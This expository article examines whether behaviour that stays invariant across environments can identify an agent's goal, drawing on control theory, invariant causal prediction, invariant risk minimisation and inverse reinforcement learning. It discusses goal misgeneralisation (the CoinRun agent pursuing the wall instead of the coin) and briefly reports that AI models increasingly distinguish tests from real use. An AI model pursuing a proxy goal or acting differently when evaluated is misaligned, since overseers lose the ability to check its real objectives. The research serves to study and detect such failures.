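# Whether invariance across environments can separate an agent's goal from its proxies and beliefs

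## The idea that a goal is what stays fixed when circumstances change

One way to infer the goal of an agent, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, is to watch it in many different settings and look for what its behaviour keeps bringing about. Its movements will differ between settings, and its beliefs about its surroundings may too, but if it has a goal, the goal should stay the same. Psychologists have long used this idea to tell purposeful action from mere motion. Researchers in artificial intelligence now use it to ask whether a trained system has acquired the goal its designers intended.

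William James gave an early version of this idea in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage reproduced on the book-review site The Bactra Review. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card and never move around its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another route. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". He drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which rise through water and stay trapped under an upturned jar, and a frog under the jar, which explores until it has swum down and around the rim. Both comparisons need the obstacle, because without one Romeo and the filings move alike, and nobody could tell from their paths which of them has an end in view.

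According to *Fritz Heider* (Malle and Ickes, 2000), the psychologist later held that people understand one another by picking out what stays unchanged relative to the stream of ongoing behaviour, and that motives have a special place among these invariances.

Infants seem to reason in a similar way. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, Hernik and Southgate (2012) showed 32 infants an animation of a red block approaching a single object. Half saw the block detour around a wall, and half saw it take the same roundabout route with no wall there. The object then moved to the other side of the screen, and a new object took its old place. Infants who had seen the wall looked longer when the block went to the new object (10.8 seconds on average) than when it took a new path to the old one (7.4 seconds). Hernik and Southgate read this as a sign that the infants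 expected the block to keep its goal. Infants who had seen no wall showed no significant difference, so repetition alone was not enough for them to attribute a goal to the block.

The full claim is that strategies change with obstacles and beliefs change with evidence, while the goal remains. Romeo illustrates the change of strategy. An example of the change of belief comes from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. The system later learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If its goal is to be right about the weather, it stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements, or from how windy the place usually is. Its answers change because its beliefs have changed, but its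 goal stays the same.

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) makes the same division in a model of how people interpret each other. The modelled agent keeps one goal $g$ throughout, while its beliefs $b_t$ change at each step $t$ as it makes new observations. It chooses action $a_t$ with probability $P(a_t \mid b_{t-1}, g)$. An observer who sees only the actions can use the model to infer the goal, but only jointly with the beliefs, because each action depends on both.

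In the everyday sense, goals change all the time. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the examples of a hungry person who finds food and then turns to other things, and of a cyclist who gets a flat tyre on the way to meet a friend and stops to fix it. The cyclist's goal is still to meet the friend, and the repair is part of the strategy for doing so. The hungry person is harder to explain this way. An observer could say that the person's lasting goal is to stay fed, or more broadly to be comfortable, but a general enough description will fit almost any behaviour. The claim that goals stay fixed therefore applies to ends, not to the steps towards them, and it is informative only if the observer names the end precisely enough for some behaviour to count against it.

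### Agents, environments and rewards

An *agent* chooses actions based on what it observes, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose them. Its *environment* is the setting in which it acts. Environments can differ in their layout, their dynamics (what each action leads to) or their distribution of situations. Many experiments use a grid world, a square board of open cells and walls on which the agent can move up, down, left or right. A policy for a grid world gives the probability of each move in each cell.

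A *reward function* assigns a numerical score to states or actions. In reinforcement learning, designers choose a reward function, and a system learns by trial and error to collect as high a score as it can. Researchers also use reward functions to represent goals. In this sense, an agent has the goal of getting a coin if it acts as though coins were what earned it points. The reward function that best describes a trained agent may differ from the one the designers used to train it.

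An agent's behaviour depends on its world model and its planner as well as its goal. The *world model* is the agent's beliefs about how its environment works and what its actions cause. The *planner* is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function and a world model into a policy. An agent whose goal is to get a coin, and who knows where the coin is, may still take a poor route because it looks only a few steps ahead or has a bad habit. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. An agent that walks away from a coin may be indifferent to coins, believe the coin is somewhere else, or plan badly.

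A *proxy* is a goal other than the intended one that would lead to the same or nearly the same behaviour in training. For example, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they mostly care about things like food and love, which were correlated with leaving descendants in the past.

### The coin and the wall

A proxy can go unnoticed if it always coincides with the goal in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward. In training, it always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. A program varied the obstacles, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves, but in every level the moves that reached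 the coin also reached the wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the trained agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals have exactly the same optimal policies under every training condition. The designers had not made a mistake in the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the coin example from goal misspecification, in which the objective that developers specify is an imperfect stand-in for what they want.

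The coin agent's failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*, which means competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations after performing well in training. Competence distinguishes it from a loss of capability. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. In training it had a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost capability, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent still navigated skilfully past the obstacles, but it followed the partner and repeatedly incurred penalties that it could observe. It ended with a lower score than an agent that did nothing would usually get.

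Incompetence and goal misgeneralisation call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with learned models of how the world changes and of reward. A better model of the world would probably make the agent less prone to incompetence. But if its model of reward is biased, the same improvement could make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

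Researchers have tried to make the definition exact but have left some gaps. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent's path in the new environment be more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents than under a mixture of "devices", which are policies that optimise nothing. They also require that the agent's reward there be low, without formally defining how low, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes. Friedl and colleagues require that the agent act optimally for some other goal in the new conditions while doing very badly by the training objective. In their definition, "very badly" means only that the expected score is much lower than the best possible one. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be able to carry out the intended goal in the new setting. Without that condition, an agent that had only lost the ability to recognise coins might count as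 having the wrong goal.

### Two questions that the test is meant to answer

People apply the invariance test to two questions. The *attribution question* is which goal an existing agent has, judging by its behaviour. The *training question* is which goal a learner will acquire from a given set of environments and kind of feedback.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) address the attribution question in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They say there is no established methodology for answering it. They told a language model to reach a goal square in a grid world and compared its moves with the best possible ones. They then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance, which suggests that it was responding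 to the task rather than to incidental features of particular grids.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, then trained many of them again with a different object as the goal. The study covered more than 100 training histories. After training, they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted per agent, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape tended to matter more than colour. Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after the second stage of training, even when those features played no part in the second goal. The latest reward function is therefore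 not enough to predict what such an agent will pursue.

In the coin game, someone who wants to know what a trained agent is after can build a new level with the coin far from the wall and watch where the agent goes. Someone about to train an agent must first choose the levels. If the coin lies beside the wall in all of them, the feedback cannot favour one goal over the other, and which one the agent learns depends on the learner's own tendencies. Langosco and colleagues expect learners to favour proxies that rely on simpler features than the intended goal or that offer more frequent reward. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if training is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, and the training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training, then it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. An agent trained on the ambiguous levels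 might still have learned the goal of getting the coin, and one would have to test that agent to find out.

The test is attractive because it could settle which goal an agent has without anyone inspecting the agent's internals or trusting the designer's description. The coin agent shows why the description is not enough, since its designers rewarded only the coin. Inspecting the internals is also difficult, and Friedl and colleagues observe that the beliefs of an uninterpretable AI system may be hidden even from its developers. But anyone who can set up the environments can observe the agent's behaviour, and Shah and colleagues define a goal so that the agent need not represent it internally.

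Arghal and colleagues doubt that behaviour alone is enough to identify an agent's goal. An agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, and a system with the wrong goal may behave well while that serves its goal. They therefore combine behavioural tests with attempts to read the model's internal representations. This concern is practical because Bengio, Clare and their co-authors report that AI models now more often distinguish test settings from real use.

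The test itself is also open to doubt, because goals are not the only things that stay fixed. Heider counted perceptions and abilities among the invariances, as well as desires. Habits can persist too. When Arghal and colleagues put a key in a grid with no door to open, their agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. A proxy that coincides with the intended goal in every training level is also exactly as invariant as that goal. In the coin game, for example, a successful agent reaches the wall during training as reliably as it reaches the coin.

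The other doubt is that "across environments" depends on what someone decides to count as a new environment. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent in many environments if every new layout counts, but in only one if the coin's position has to change. Varying the layouts did not show whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the wall. An observer who wants to tell these apart must already suspect that the coin's position matters, which is a judgement about what the task is.

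## Stating the test: what must stay the same, and across what

An observer can't see a goal directly, so to test whether it stays the same, they must choose something else to measure and specify the changes across which that measurement should stay constant. Researchers have approached this in three ways. Some psychologists look for a variable that the agent protects from disturbance. Statisticians look for predictors whose relation to an outcome is the same in every environment. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour, look for a single reward function that explains what the agent does in every environment.

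### Disturbing a variable to see whether the agent restores it

The *test for the controlled variable* comes from perceptual control theory, which William T. Powers set out in 1973. In it, a person works rather like a thermostat, comparing what they perceive with a reference value and acting to reduce the difference. The *controlled variable* is the quantity that the agent keeps near its reference value, and a *disturbance* is anything other than the agent's own actions that would move it.

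Marken (2014) describes the procedure in *Doing Research on Purpose*. The tester guesses which variable the agent controls, applies disturbances that should move that variable if the agent is not controlling it, and measures how far it moves. If it moves about as far as expected, the tester drops the guess and tries another. If none of the disturbances has its expected effect, the tester accepts the guess.

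A heated room makes a small numerical example, using a simplified form of the equations that Marken gives in *The Study of Living Control Systems*:

$$h = G(r - q), \qquad q = d + h$$

Here $q$ is the room's temperature, $d$ is the temperature it would have without heating, $h$ is the warming that the heater supplies, $r$ is the thermostat's setting and $G$ is the strength of its response. Solving the two equations together gives $q = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)$. If $r$ is 20 degrees and $G$ is 99, then on a day when the unheated room would be at 10 degrees, the heater adds 9.9 degrees and the room settles at 19.9. On a colder day, when the unheated room would be at 0, the heater adds 19.8 and the room settles at 19.8. A disturbance of 10 degrees has lowered the room's temperature by a tenth of a degree, so the tester accepts the guess that the thermostat controls the room's temperature.

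A rival guess is that the thermostat keeps the room about 10 degrees warmer than it would otherwise be. This fits the first day just as well, but it predicts a room at about 10 degrees on the second day, so the tester can reject it.

As with Romeo and the filings, watching is a poor substitute for disturbing what is being watched. In one of Marken's computer demonstrations, three cars appear to follow a red car around a screen, but only one is programmed to follow it. The other two just happen to be moving along the same path. When the viewer pushes the red car off course with the mouse, the programmed car goes after it and the other two carry on as before.

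In another demonstration, a person moves three figures at once with a mouse while trying to steer only one, and the computer gives each figure its own random pushes. A program can identify the steered figure because its path correlates least with the pushes it receives. Marken asked six people to identify the intended figure by watching the movements, over 20 trials each. In this small sample, four people did no better than chance (one in three), and the other two were right about 65% of the time.

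The test has also produced evidence against a serious hypothesis. Some researchers proposed that a fielder catches a ball by running so that the ball's image traces a straight line across the visual field. Marken reports a study that tested this on dogs chasing Frisbees, which fly so irregularly that the line would stay straight only if the dog were controlling it, and the lines were far from straight.

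Two other candidates, the speed of the image and its acceleration, were harder to separate because it is difficult to disturb one without the other. The researchers instead simulated a pursuer of each kind and compared the simulations with real pursuers chasing toy helicopters. The model that controlled speed accounted for 93% of the variance in the pursuers' movements, compared with 75% for the model that controlled acceleration. This favours speed over acceleration, but a variable that nobody simulated might fit better.

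The tester therefore has to supply the list of guesses, be able to disturb each variable, and estimate what the disturbance would do if the agent did nothing. Without that estimate, a boulder that barely moves when someone leans on it would seem to be controlling its position.

*Ensoul* (2023), a proposal for self-organising low-power machines, points out that a successful test finds only the variable a system controls during a particular task. It does not find every variable the system could control, or show how the reference value might change. People's reference values do change. Marken gives the example of someone who does nothing about another person's coldness. They may be indifferent to how close they are to that person, or they may be controlling closeness and want very little of it. A disturbance in the other direction, such as sudden friendliness, could show which is true.

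### Predictors whose relation to an outcome stays the same

*Invariant causal prediction* (ICP) does not require the tester to create the disturbances. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start with an outcome $Y$, a list of possible predictors $X_1, \dots, X_p$, and records from several environments. For each set $S$ of predictors, they test whether the distribution of $Y$ given those predictors is the same in every pair of environments $e$ and $f$:

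$$P(Y^e \mid X^e_S = x) = P(Y^f \mid X^f_S = x)$$

In the linear version, this means one regression equation with one error distribution must fit all the environments. ICP tests every possible set of predictors, including the empty set, and outputs only the predictors that belong to every set that passes.

The set of all direct causes of $Y$ passes the test as long as changes of environment don't alter the process that produces $Y$. Suppose $Y$ is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise. A change of environment may alter the values of those causes, what influences them, or the effects of $Y$, but the equation for $Y$ stays the same, and so does the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes. A set that omits a direct cause can fail, because the omitted cause may behave differently in different environments.

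Peters and colleagues illustrate this with data from experiments that switched off genes one at a time. The activity of one gene varied more in the experimental data than in ordinary observations, so the empty set failed the test. Once they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing that gene passed.

Other sets may pass too, and the tester does not know which one is the true set of causes, so ICP takes the intersection of all the sets that pass. If the true set is among them, everything in the intersection belongs to it. The true set fails only when the statistical test makes an error, and the tester can limit the probability of that to, say, 5%. ICP therefore has at least a 95% chance of naming no false causes.

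The drawback is that it may identify no causes. With only one environment, there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the output is empty. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, note that this happens easily when the environments differ too little. They also prove that deciding whether any useful invariant set exists is NP-hard even with two environments, so a fast general method probably does not exist.

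The tester has to choose the outcome, include its direct causes among the predictors, and sort the records into environments. The tester must also be confident that no difference between environments directly affects the outcome, but doesn't need to know what the differences were or which variables they affected.

### One best predictor for every environment

ICP works with variables that someone has already named. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) is meant for raw data such as images, where a learner first has to find useful features. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain the idea with three variables. $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$:

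$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0, 1)$$

$N(0, \sigma^2)$ stands for random noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best multiplier for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ is 1 in both environments. For $X_2$, it is about 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. $X_2$ predicts $Y$ much better than $X_1$ does in these environments, because it is $Y$ plus a little noise. But its relation to $Y$ changes between environments, and it could be useless in a new environment where something else set its value.

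ICP would reject even $X_1$ here, because the amount of noise in $Y$ differs between the environments. IRM requires only that the best prediction rule be the same:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

$\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ is the set of training environments. $\Phi$ turns the raw input into features, and $w$ turns the features into a prediction, so $w \circ \Phi$ is the whole predictor. $R^e$ is its average error in environment $e$. $\bar{w}$ stands for any rule that could replace $w$, and "arg min" is the set of those with the smallest error.

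The problem has two levels. At the inner level, the learner takes some features as given and finds the best rule for each environment separately. The features are admissible only if a single rule $w$ is best in every environment. At the outer level, the learner chooses the admissible features that give the smallest total error. It needs this second level because "not all invariances are interesting", as Arjovsky and colleagues put it. Even features that discard all the information can satisfy the constraint. In the example, the best prediction of $Y$ without any features is zero in both environments.

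The exact problem is hard to solve, so in practice the method adds a penalty for violating the constraint. The tester again supplies the outcome and the environments, along with a measure of error and a family of possible features. The environments may change how noisy $Y$ is, but not its expected value given its direct causes.

### One reward function for every environment

A reward function expresses a goal more directly than a list of predictors does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who watches an agent act optimally in several environments and looks for a single reward function that would make its policy optimal in all of them. This requirement is stricter than finding a separate reward function for each environment, which is always possible.

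In a given environment, a reward function $R$, here a score for each state, fits the agent's policy $\pi$ if, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

$P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and $P_a$ contains the same probabilities for action $a$. $I$ is the identity matrix. The value of a reward is multiplied by the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The expression $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. The inequality therefore means that the agent could not gain by taking action $a$ once and then returning to its policy.

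Suppose an agent chooses between two doors and stays in whichever room it enters. In one environment the doors lead to rooms A and B, and the agent enters B. Any reward function that fits this choice must score B at least as highly as A. In another environment the doors lead to B and C, and the agent enters C, so C must score at least as highly as B. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C fit both choices, while scores of 0, 2 and 1 fit only the first.

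Each new environment can remove candidates from the set of reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour. With too little variation, the reward test therefore leaves a large set of possible goals, whereas ICP returns an empty set of causes. No amount of evidence can rule out a constant reward function, because an agent that gives every state the same score has no reason to prefer one action to another. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, also makes no difference to behaviour, so the test can't distinguish between the resulting reward functions.

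Amin and Singh show that well-chosen environments can remove the rest of the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a related result for agents with an incentive to vary their choices.

The tester must specify the possible states and actions, the probabilities that connect them in each environment, and the discount factor. The tester must also assume that the agent always acts optimally.

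### Applying ICP and IRM to an agent

The definitions of ICP and IRM don't include goals, so anyone applying them to an agent must decide what the outcome, the predictors and the environments are. Researchers have made this choice in at least three ways.

| Question | Outcome | Predictors | How environments differ | What the method finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The agent's action | Parts of what it observes | In features the agent ignores | What the agent responds to |
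| Attribution | Whether a step is expert-level | The states before and after the step, and the action | In the expert, the dynamics or the starting state | A reward function |
| Training | The reward in training | Variables describing the state | In variables that do not influence the reward | What the reward depends on |

Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, treat the action as the outcome. They want to imitate an expert in environments where nobody has recorded the expert's behaviour. They divide each observation into noise and a part that the expert responds to, and look for the part whose relation to the expert's actions is the same in every environment. A driver's actions, for example, depend on the road and the other cars but not on the scenery, which can change between environments.

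This finds the cues for an action but not its goal. The brake lights of the car in front cause the driver to brake, but the driver's goal is to avoid a collision, and whether a collision happens is an effect of braking. ICP and IRM are designed to discard effects of the outcome variable (here, braking), as they discard $X_2$ in the example above. The driver's wish to avoid collisions is a cause of braking, but if it never varies, no statistical comparison can pick it out as a predictor, and in a regression it becomes part of the intercept.

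Feedback makes this problem harder. In an experiment by Marken, a participant used a mouse to hold a cursor on a target while a computer pushed the cursor about. The participant could see the cursor but not the pushes, yet the cursor's distance from the target explained only 5% of the variance in the mouse movements, or 12% after allowing for reaction time. A model of a controller with the goal of keeping the cursor on the target explained 99%. The participant cancelled the pushes so well that the cursor hardly moved, and the mouse movements were almost a mirror image of the pushes. Someone looking for the best predictor of the participant's actions would therefore have chosen the pushes, which the participant could not see.

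The relation between disturbance and action is not stable either. If the thermostat is moved to a better-insulated house, where each unit of fuel warms the room twice as much, it will burn about half as much fuel for each degree of cold, although its setting has not changed. In principle, ICP could still pick out the room's temperature, because the thermostat responds to it by the same rule in both houses. But Peters and colleagues exclude feedback loops that pass through the outcome, and a controlling agent is part of such a loop. Bica and colleagues break the loop into steps by recording each observation before the action that follows it, but the tester must still detect the effect of a variable that the agent keeps almost constant.

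Bica and colleagues' assumptions about environments also introduce a circularity. The task must be the same in every environment, and so must the distribution of the part of the observation that the expert responds to. In the coin game, moving the coin is allowed if the agent ignores coins, but may break the second assumption if the agent responds to them. To decide whether the new level is admissible, the observer would first have to know whether the agent responds to coins, which is close to what the observer wanted to find out.

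Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, come closer to goals by choosing a different outcome. Their outcome is a label that marks a step as expert-level, and its probability rises with the reward for that step:

$$P(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) \propto \exp\big(r(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

$O_t$ is the label at time $t$, and $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. If the relation between steps and labels is the same for all sources of data, the reward function is also the same. But nobody observes the labels, so the method assumes that they apply to the experts' steps.

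What counts as a different source also matters. Ovinnikov and colleagues treat each expert as having individual preferences that slightly alter the reward for the true task, and try to remove these alterations. This makes sense for finding out what the task is, but a preference that no other expert shares may be part of what a particular expert wants.

For the training question, *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) takes the reward as the outcome and the state variables as the predictors. An agent needs to track more than the direct causes of the reward. In the coin game, the reward depends directly on touching the coin, but the agent must also track the enemies and obstacles that determine whether it will reach the coin. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) therefore looks for all the causal ancestors of the *return*, which is the reward added up over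 time. These are its direct causes, the causes of those causes, and so on.

Even a complete list of these variables describes the designers' reward, which may differ from the learner's goal. In the original coin levels, a set containing only the coin and a set containing only the wall both pass ICP's test. The two sets share no members, so ICP's output is empty. That output correctly reflects the evidence, but it doesn't indicate which goal the learner will acquire.

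### Fixed things that are not goals

Laws of nature also stay the same across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues mention Newton's law of gravitation, which holds for both apples and planets, though neither has a goal. Similarly, if a puff of air makes a person blink reflexively with the same probability wherever they are, the puff passes ICP's test as a cause of blinking, but we learn nothing from this about what the person wants.

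Discount factors are harder to set aside, because they affect what an agent chooses. In Bica and colleagues' set-up, the discount factor is fixed across environments. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can have a small prize worth 1 now or a large prize worth 2 after two more steps. It values the large prize at $2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$ now, so it takes the small one wherever it meets the same choice. Its discount factor is as constant as its liking for prizes but isn't part of its goal. An observer who wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will calculate that the large prize is worth 1.62 now, reject the agent's actual reward function, and perhaps conclude that the agent prefers small prizes.

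Whether a habit passes the reward test depends on what the tester lets rewards attach to. Take an agent that always uses the right-hand door. In one environment the right-hand door leads to room B and the left-hand door to room A, and in a second environment the rooms are swapped. If only rooms can have scores, as in Amin and Singh's set-up, the agent's choice in the first environment requires B to score at least as highly as A, and its choice in the second requires the reverse. The two rooms must then have equal scores, so the test reveals no preference between them. Ovinnikov and colleagues let rewards depend on actions as well. A reward of one point for using the right-hand door then fits the agent's behaviour in both environments, so the habit looks like a goal.

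The test for the controlled variable requires the agent to change its actions to keep the variable steady, which excludes some of these cases. The agent with the door habit acts the same when the rooms are swapped, so it is not controlling which room it ends up in. But the thermostat would pass the test, and so probably would some reflexes, such as the narrowing of the pupil in bright light, which partly cancels the increase in light reaching the retina. Marken counts a thermostat as a control system and treats control as equivalent to purpose. Someone who thinks a goal requires something more, such as the ability to find a new route when the usual one is blocked, would have to test for that separately. Romeo would pass such a test, but a thermostat with a broken heater would not.

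## Dividing the behaviour into environments

ICP, IRM and the search for a shared reward function all start from records already sorted into environments. The same recorded games could be sorted by date, difficulty, level designer or coin position, and each way of sorting them is an *environment partition*. A cue that is invariant under one partition may vary under another, so the choice of partition can determine which goal an observer attributes to the agent.

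### One set of records, different verdicts

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two binary features and a binary label. The table below uses the same numbers for an illustrative coin game. On each move the agent goes left or right, which is the outcome $Y$. $X_1$ is the side the coin is on, and $X_2$ is the side the end wall is on. Each variable is "left" half of the time. The top row covers all the records, and the other rows show two ways of sorting them into equal halves.

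| Records | Towards both | Coin only | Wall only | Neither | Total towards coin | Total towards wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| First partition, half A | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| First partition, half B | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Second partition, half C | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
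| Second partition, half D | 0.595 | 0.105 | 0.255 | 0.045 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Both partitions divide the same records, but IRM would keep a different feature under each. Under the first, the agent goes towards the coin 75% of the time in both halves, but towards the wall 80% of the time in one half and 90% in the other. IRM would therefore keep the coin side as a feature and discard the wall side. Under the second, the agent goes towards the wall 85% of the time in both halves, but towards the coin 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other, so IRM would keep the wall side instead. ICP would select neither feature under either partition, because the agent goes left 50% of the time in every half and the empty set also passes.

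The result depends on how the observer divides the records. If the observer sorts them at random, both halves will look like the top row, every set of cues will pass, and IRM will use the coin and the wall together because they predict best together. If the observer separates moves to the left from moves to the right, no cue will pass, since every move in the first group is to the left wherever the coin lies.

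The illustration borrows only the arithmetic from Lin and colleagues' example. In their example the label causes the unstable feature, whereas an agent's movement towards a wall does not affect where the wall is. For the table to describe a real coin game, the halves would have to differ in some third feature that also influences the agent.

Lin and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They call a feature *spurious* if it helps to predict the outcome but its relation to the outcome is not stable. Take any process with some invariant and some spurious features, and pool its records, which means merging them without environment labels. There is always another process that produces the same pooled distribution but has different invariant features, at least one of which was spurious in the original. With one feature of each kind, the proof relies on the fact that a joint distribution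 can be factored in any order:

$$P(X_1)\,P(Y \mid X_1)\,P(X_2 \mid X_1, Y) \;=\; P(X_2)\,P(Y \mid X_2)\,P(X_1 \mid X_2, Y)$$

The process on the left first draws the coin side, then a direction that depends on it, then the wall side. The process on the right starts with the wall side. Both reproduce every proportion in the pooled records, so collecting more records would not help tell them apart. When Lin and colleagues supply the partition, which adds information the pooled records lack, IRM can identify the right feature in either case.

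Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a similar result for graph data. They construct two sets of training environments with the same pooled distribution and show that any learning algorithm must fail on at least one of them. To avoid this, they assume that the invariant and spurious parts always differ in how strongly they are related to the label. They say that this resolves Lin and colleagues' example, but both partitions in the table satisfy the assumption, since the wall is the stronger cue in all four halves. An observer would still have to know whether the goal is the stronger or the weaker cue.

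### Coloured MNIST and its reverse

Coloured MNIST, a common test of invariant learning, uses the same numbers. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that a digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green, so that the colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

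Shape corresponds to the coin under the first partition, and colour corresponds to the wall. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled images, produced a model that was right on 87.4% of training images but only 17.1% of test images, because it relied mainly on colour. The IRM model was right on 70.8% of training images and 66.9% of test images. A predictor that uses only shape can score at most 75%.

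Lin and colleagues then built the reverse dataset, MCOLOR, in which colour is the invariant feature. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in every environment. Shape agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The pooled training images have the same proportions as those of Coloured MNIST.

They compared IRM, which received the partition, with methods that did not. One of these was EIIL, which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel designed to work out a partition from pooled data (*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, 2021).

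| Method | Receives the partition | Test accuracy, Coloured MNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary training on the invariant feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL did as well as IRM on Coloured MNIST, and slightly better in Creager and colleagues' experiments (68.4% against 65.5%). On MCOLOR it failed badly, because it again treated shape as the invariant feature. IRM succeeded on both datasets, but the experimenters who supplied its partitions had built the data and knew which feature should vary.

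### Inferring a partition from a model's mistakes

EIIL starts from the requirement that the average label, given a model's features, should be the same in both environments:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h, e_2]$$

Here $\Phi(X)$ stands for the features the model extracts from an input, and $h$ is any value they can take. The method first trains a reference model on the pooled data in the ordinary way. It then holds this model fixed and assigns each record to one of two environments so that the model violates the requirement as badly as possible. In practice, it adjusts each record's probability of belonging to each environment. Finally, it trains a new model to be invariant across the inferred environments.

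With the coin and the wall, the reference model would mostly rely on the wall side, the better cue, which matches the direction of 85% of moves. One partition that violates the requirement as badly as possible puts moves towards the wall in one group and moves away from it in the other. The wall side then matches the direction of every move in the first group and none in the second. The coin side matches the direction of $0.6375/0.85 = 75\%$ of moves in the first group and $0.1125/0.15 = 75\%$ in the second. EIIL would therefore select the coin, whichever of the two partitions in the table was right. The same arithmetic explains why EIIL selected shape in both image datasets.

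The method assumes that ordinary training learns the wrong feature. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that their result requires prior knowledge of the spurious feature or a reference model that extracts it. They tested the assumption by changing how many labels they flipped at random in Coloured MNIST. With more than 20% flipped, EIIL did at least as well as IRM. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape became the better cue, so the reference model learned shape and EIIL failed. When they instead supplied a reference model they had programmed to use colour, EIIL worked at every level of label noise.

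Where the assumption holds, the gains can be large. In the Waterbirds dataset, most pictures show land birds against land and water birds against water. EIIL raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for a method that was given the combinations. EIIL worked better with a reference model that had not finished training. Creager and colleagues suspect this is because models learn easy features, such as background colour, first. Someone who stops training early for this reason assumes that the easy feature is the wrong one.

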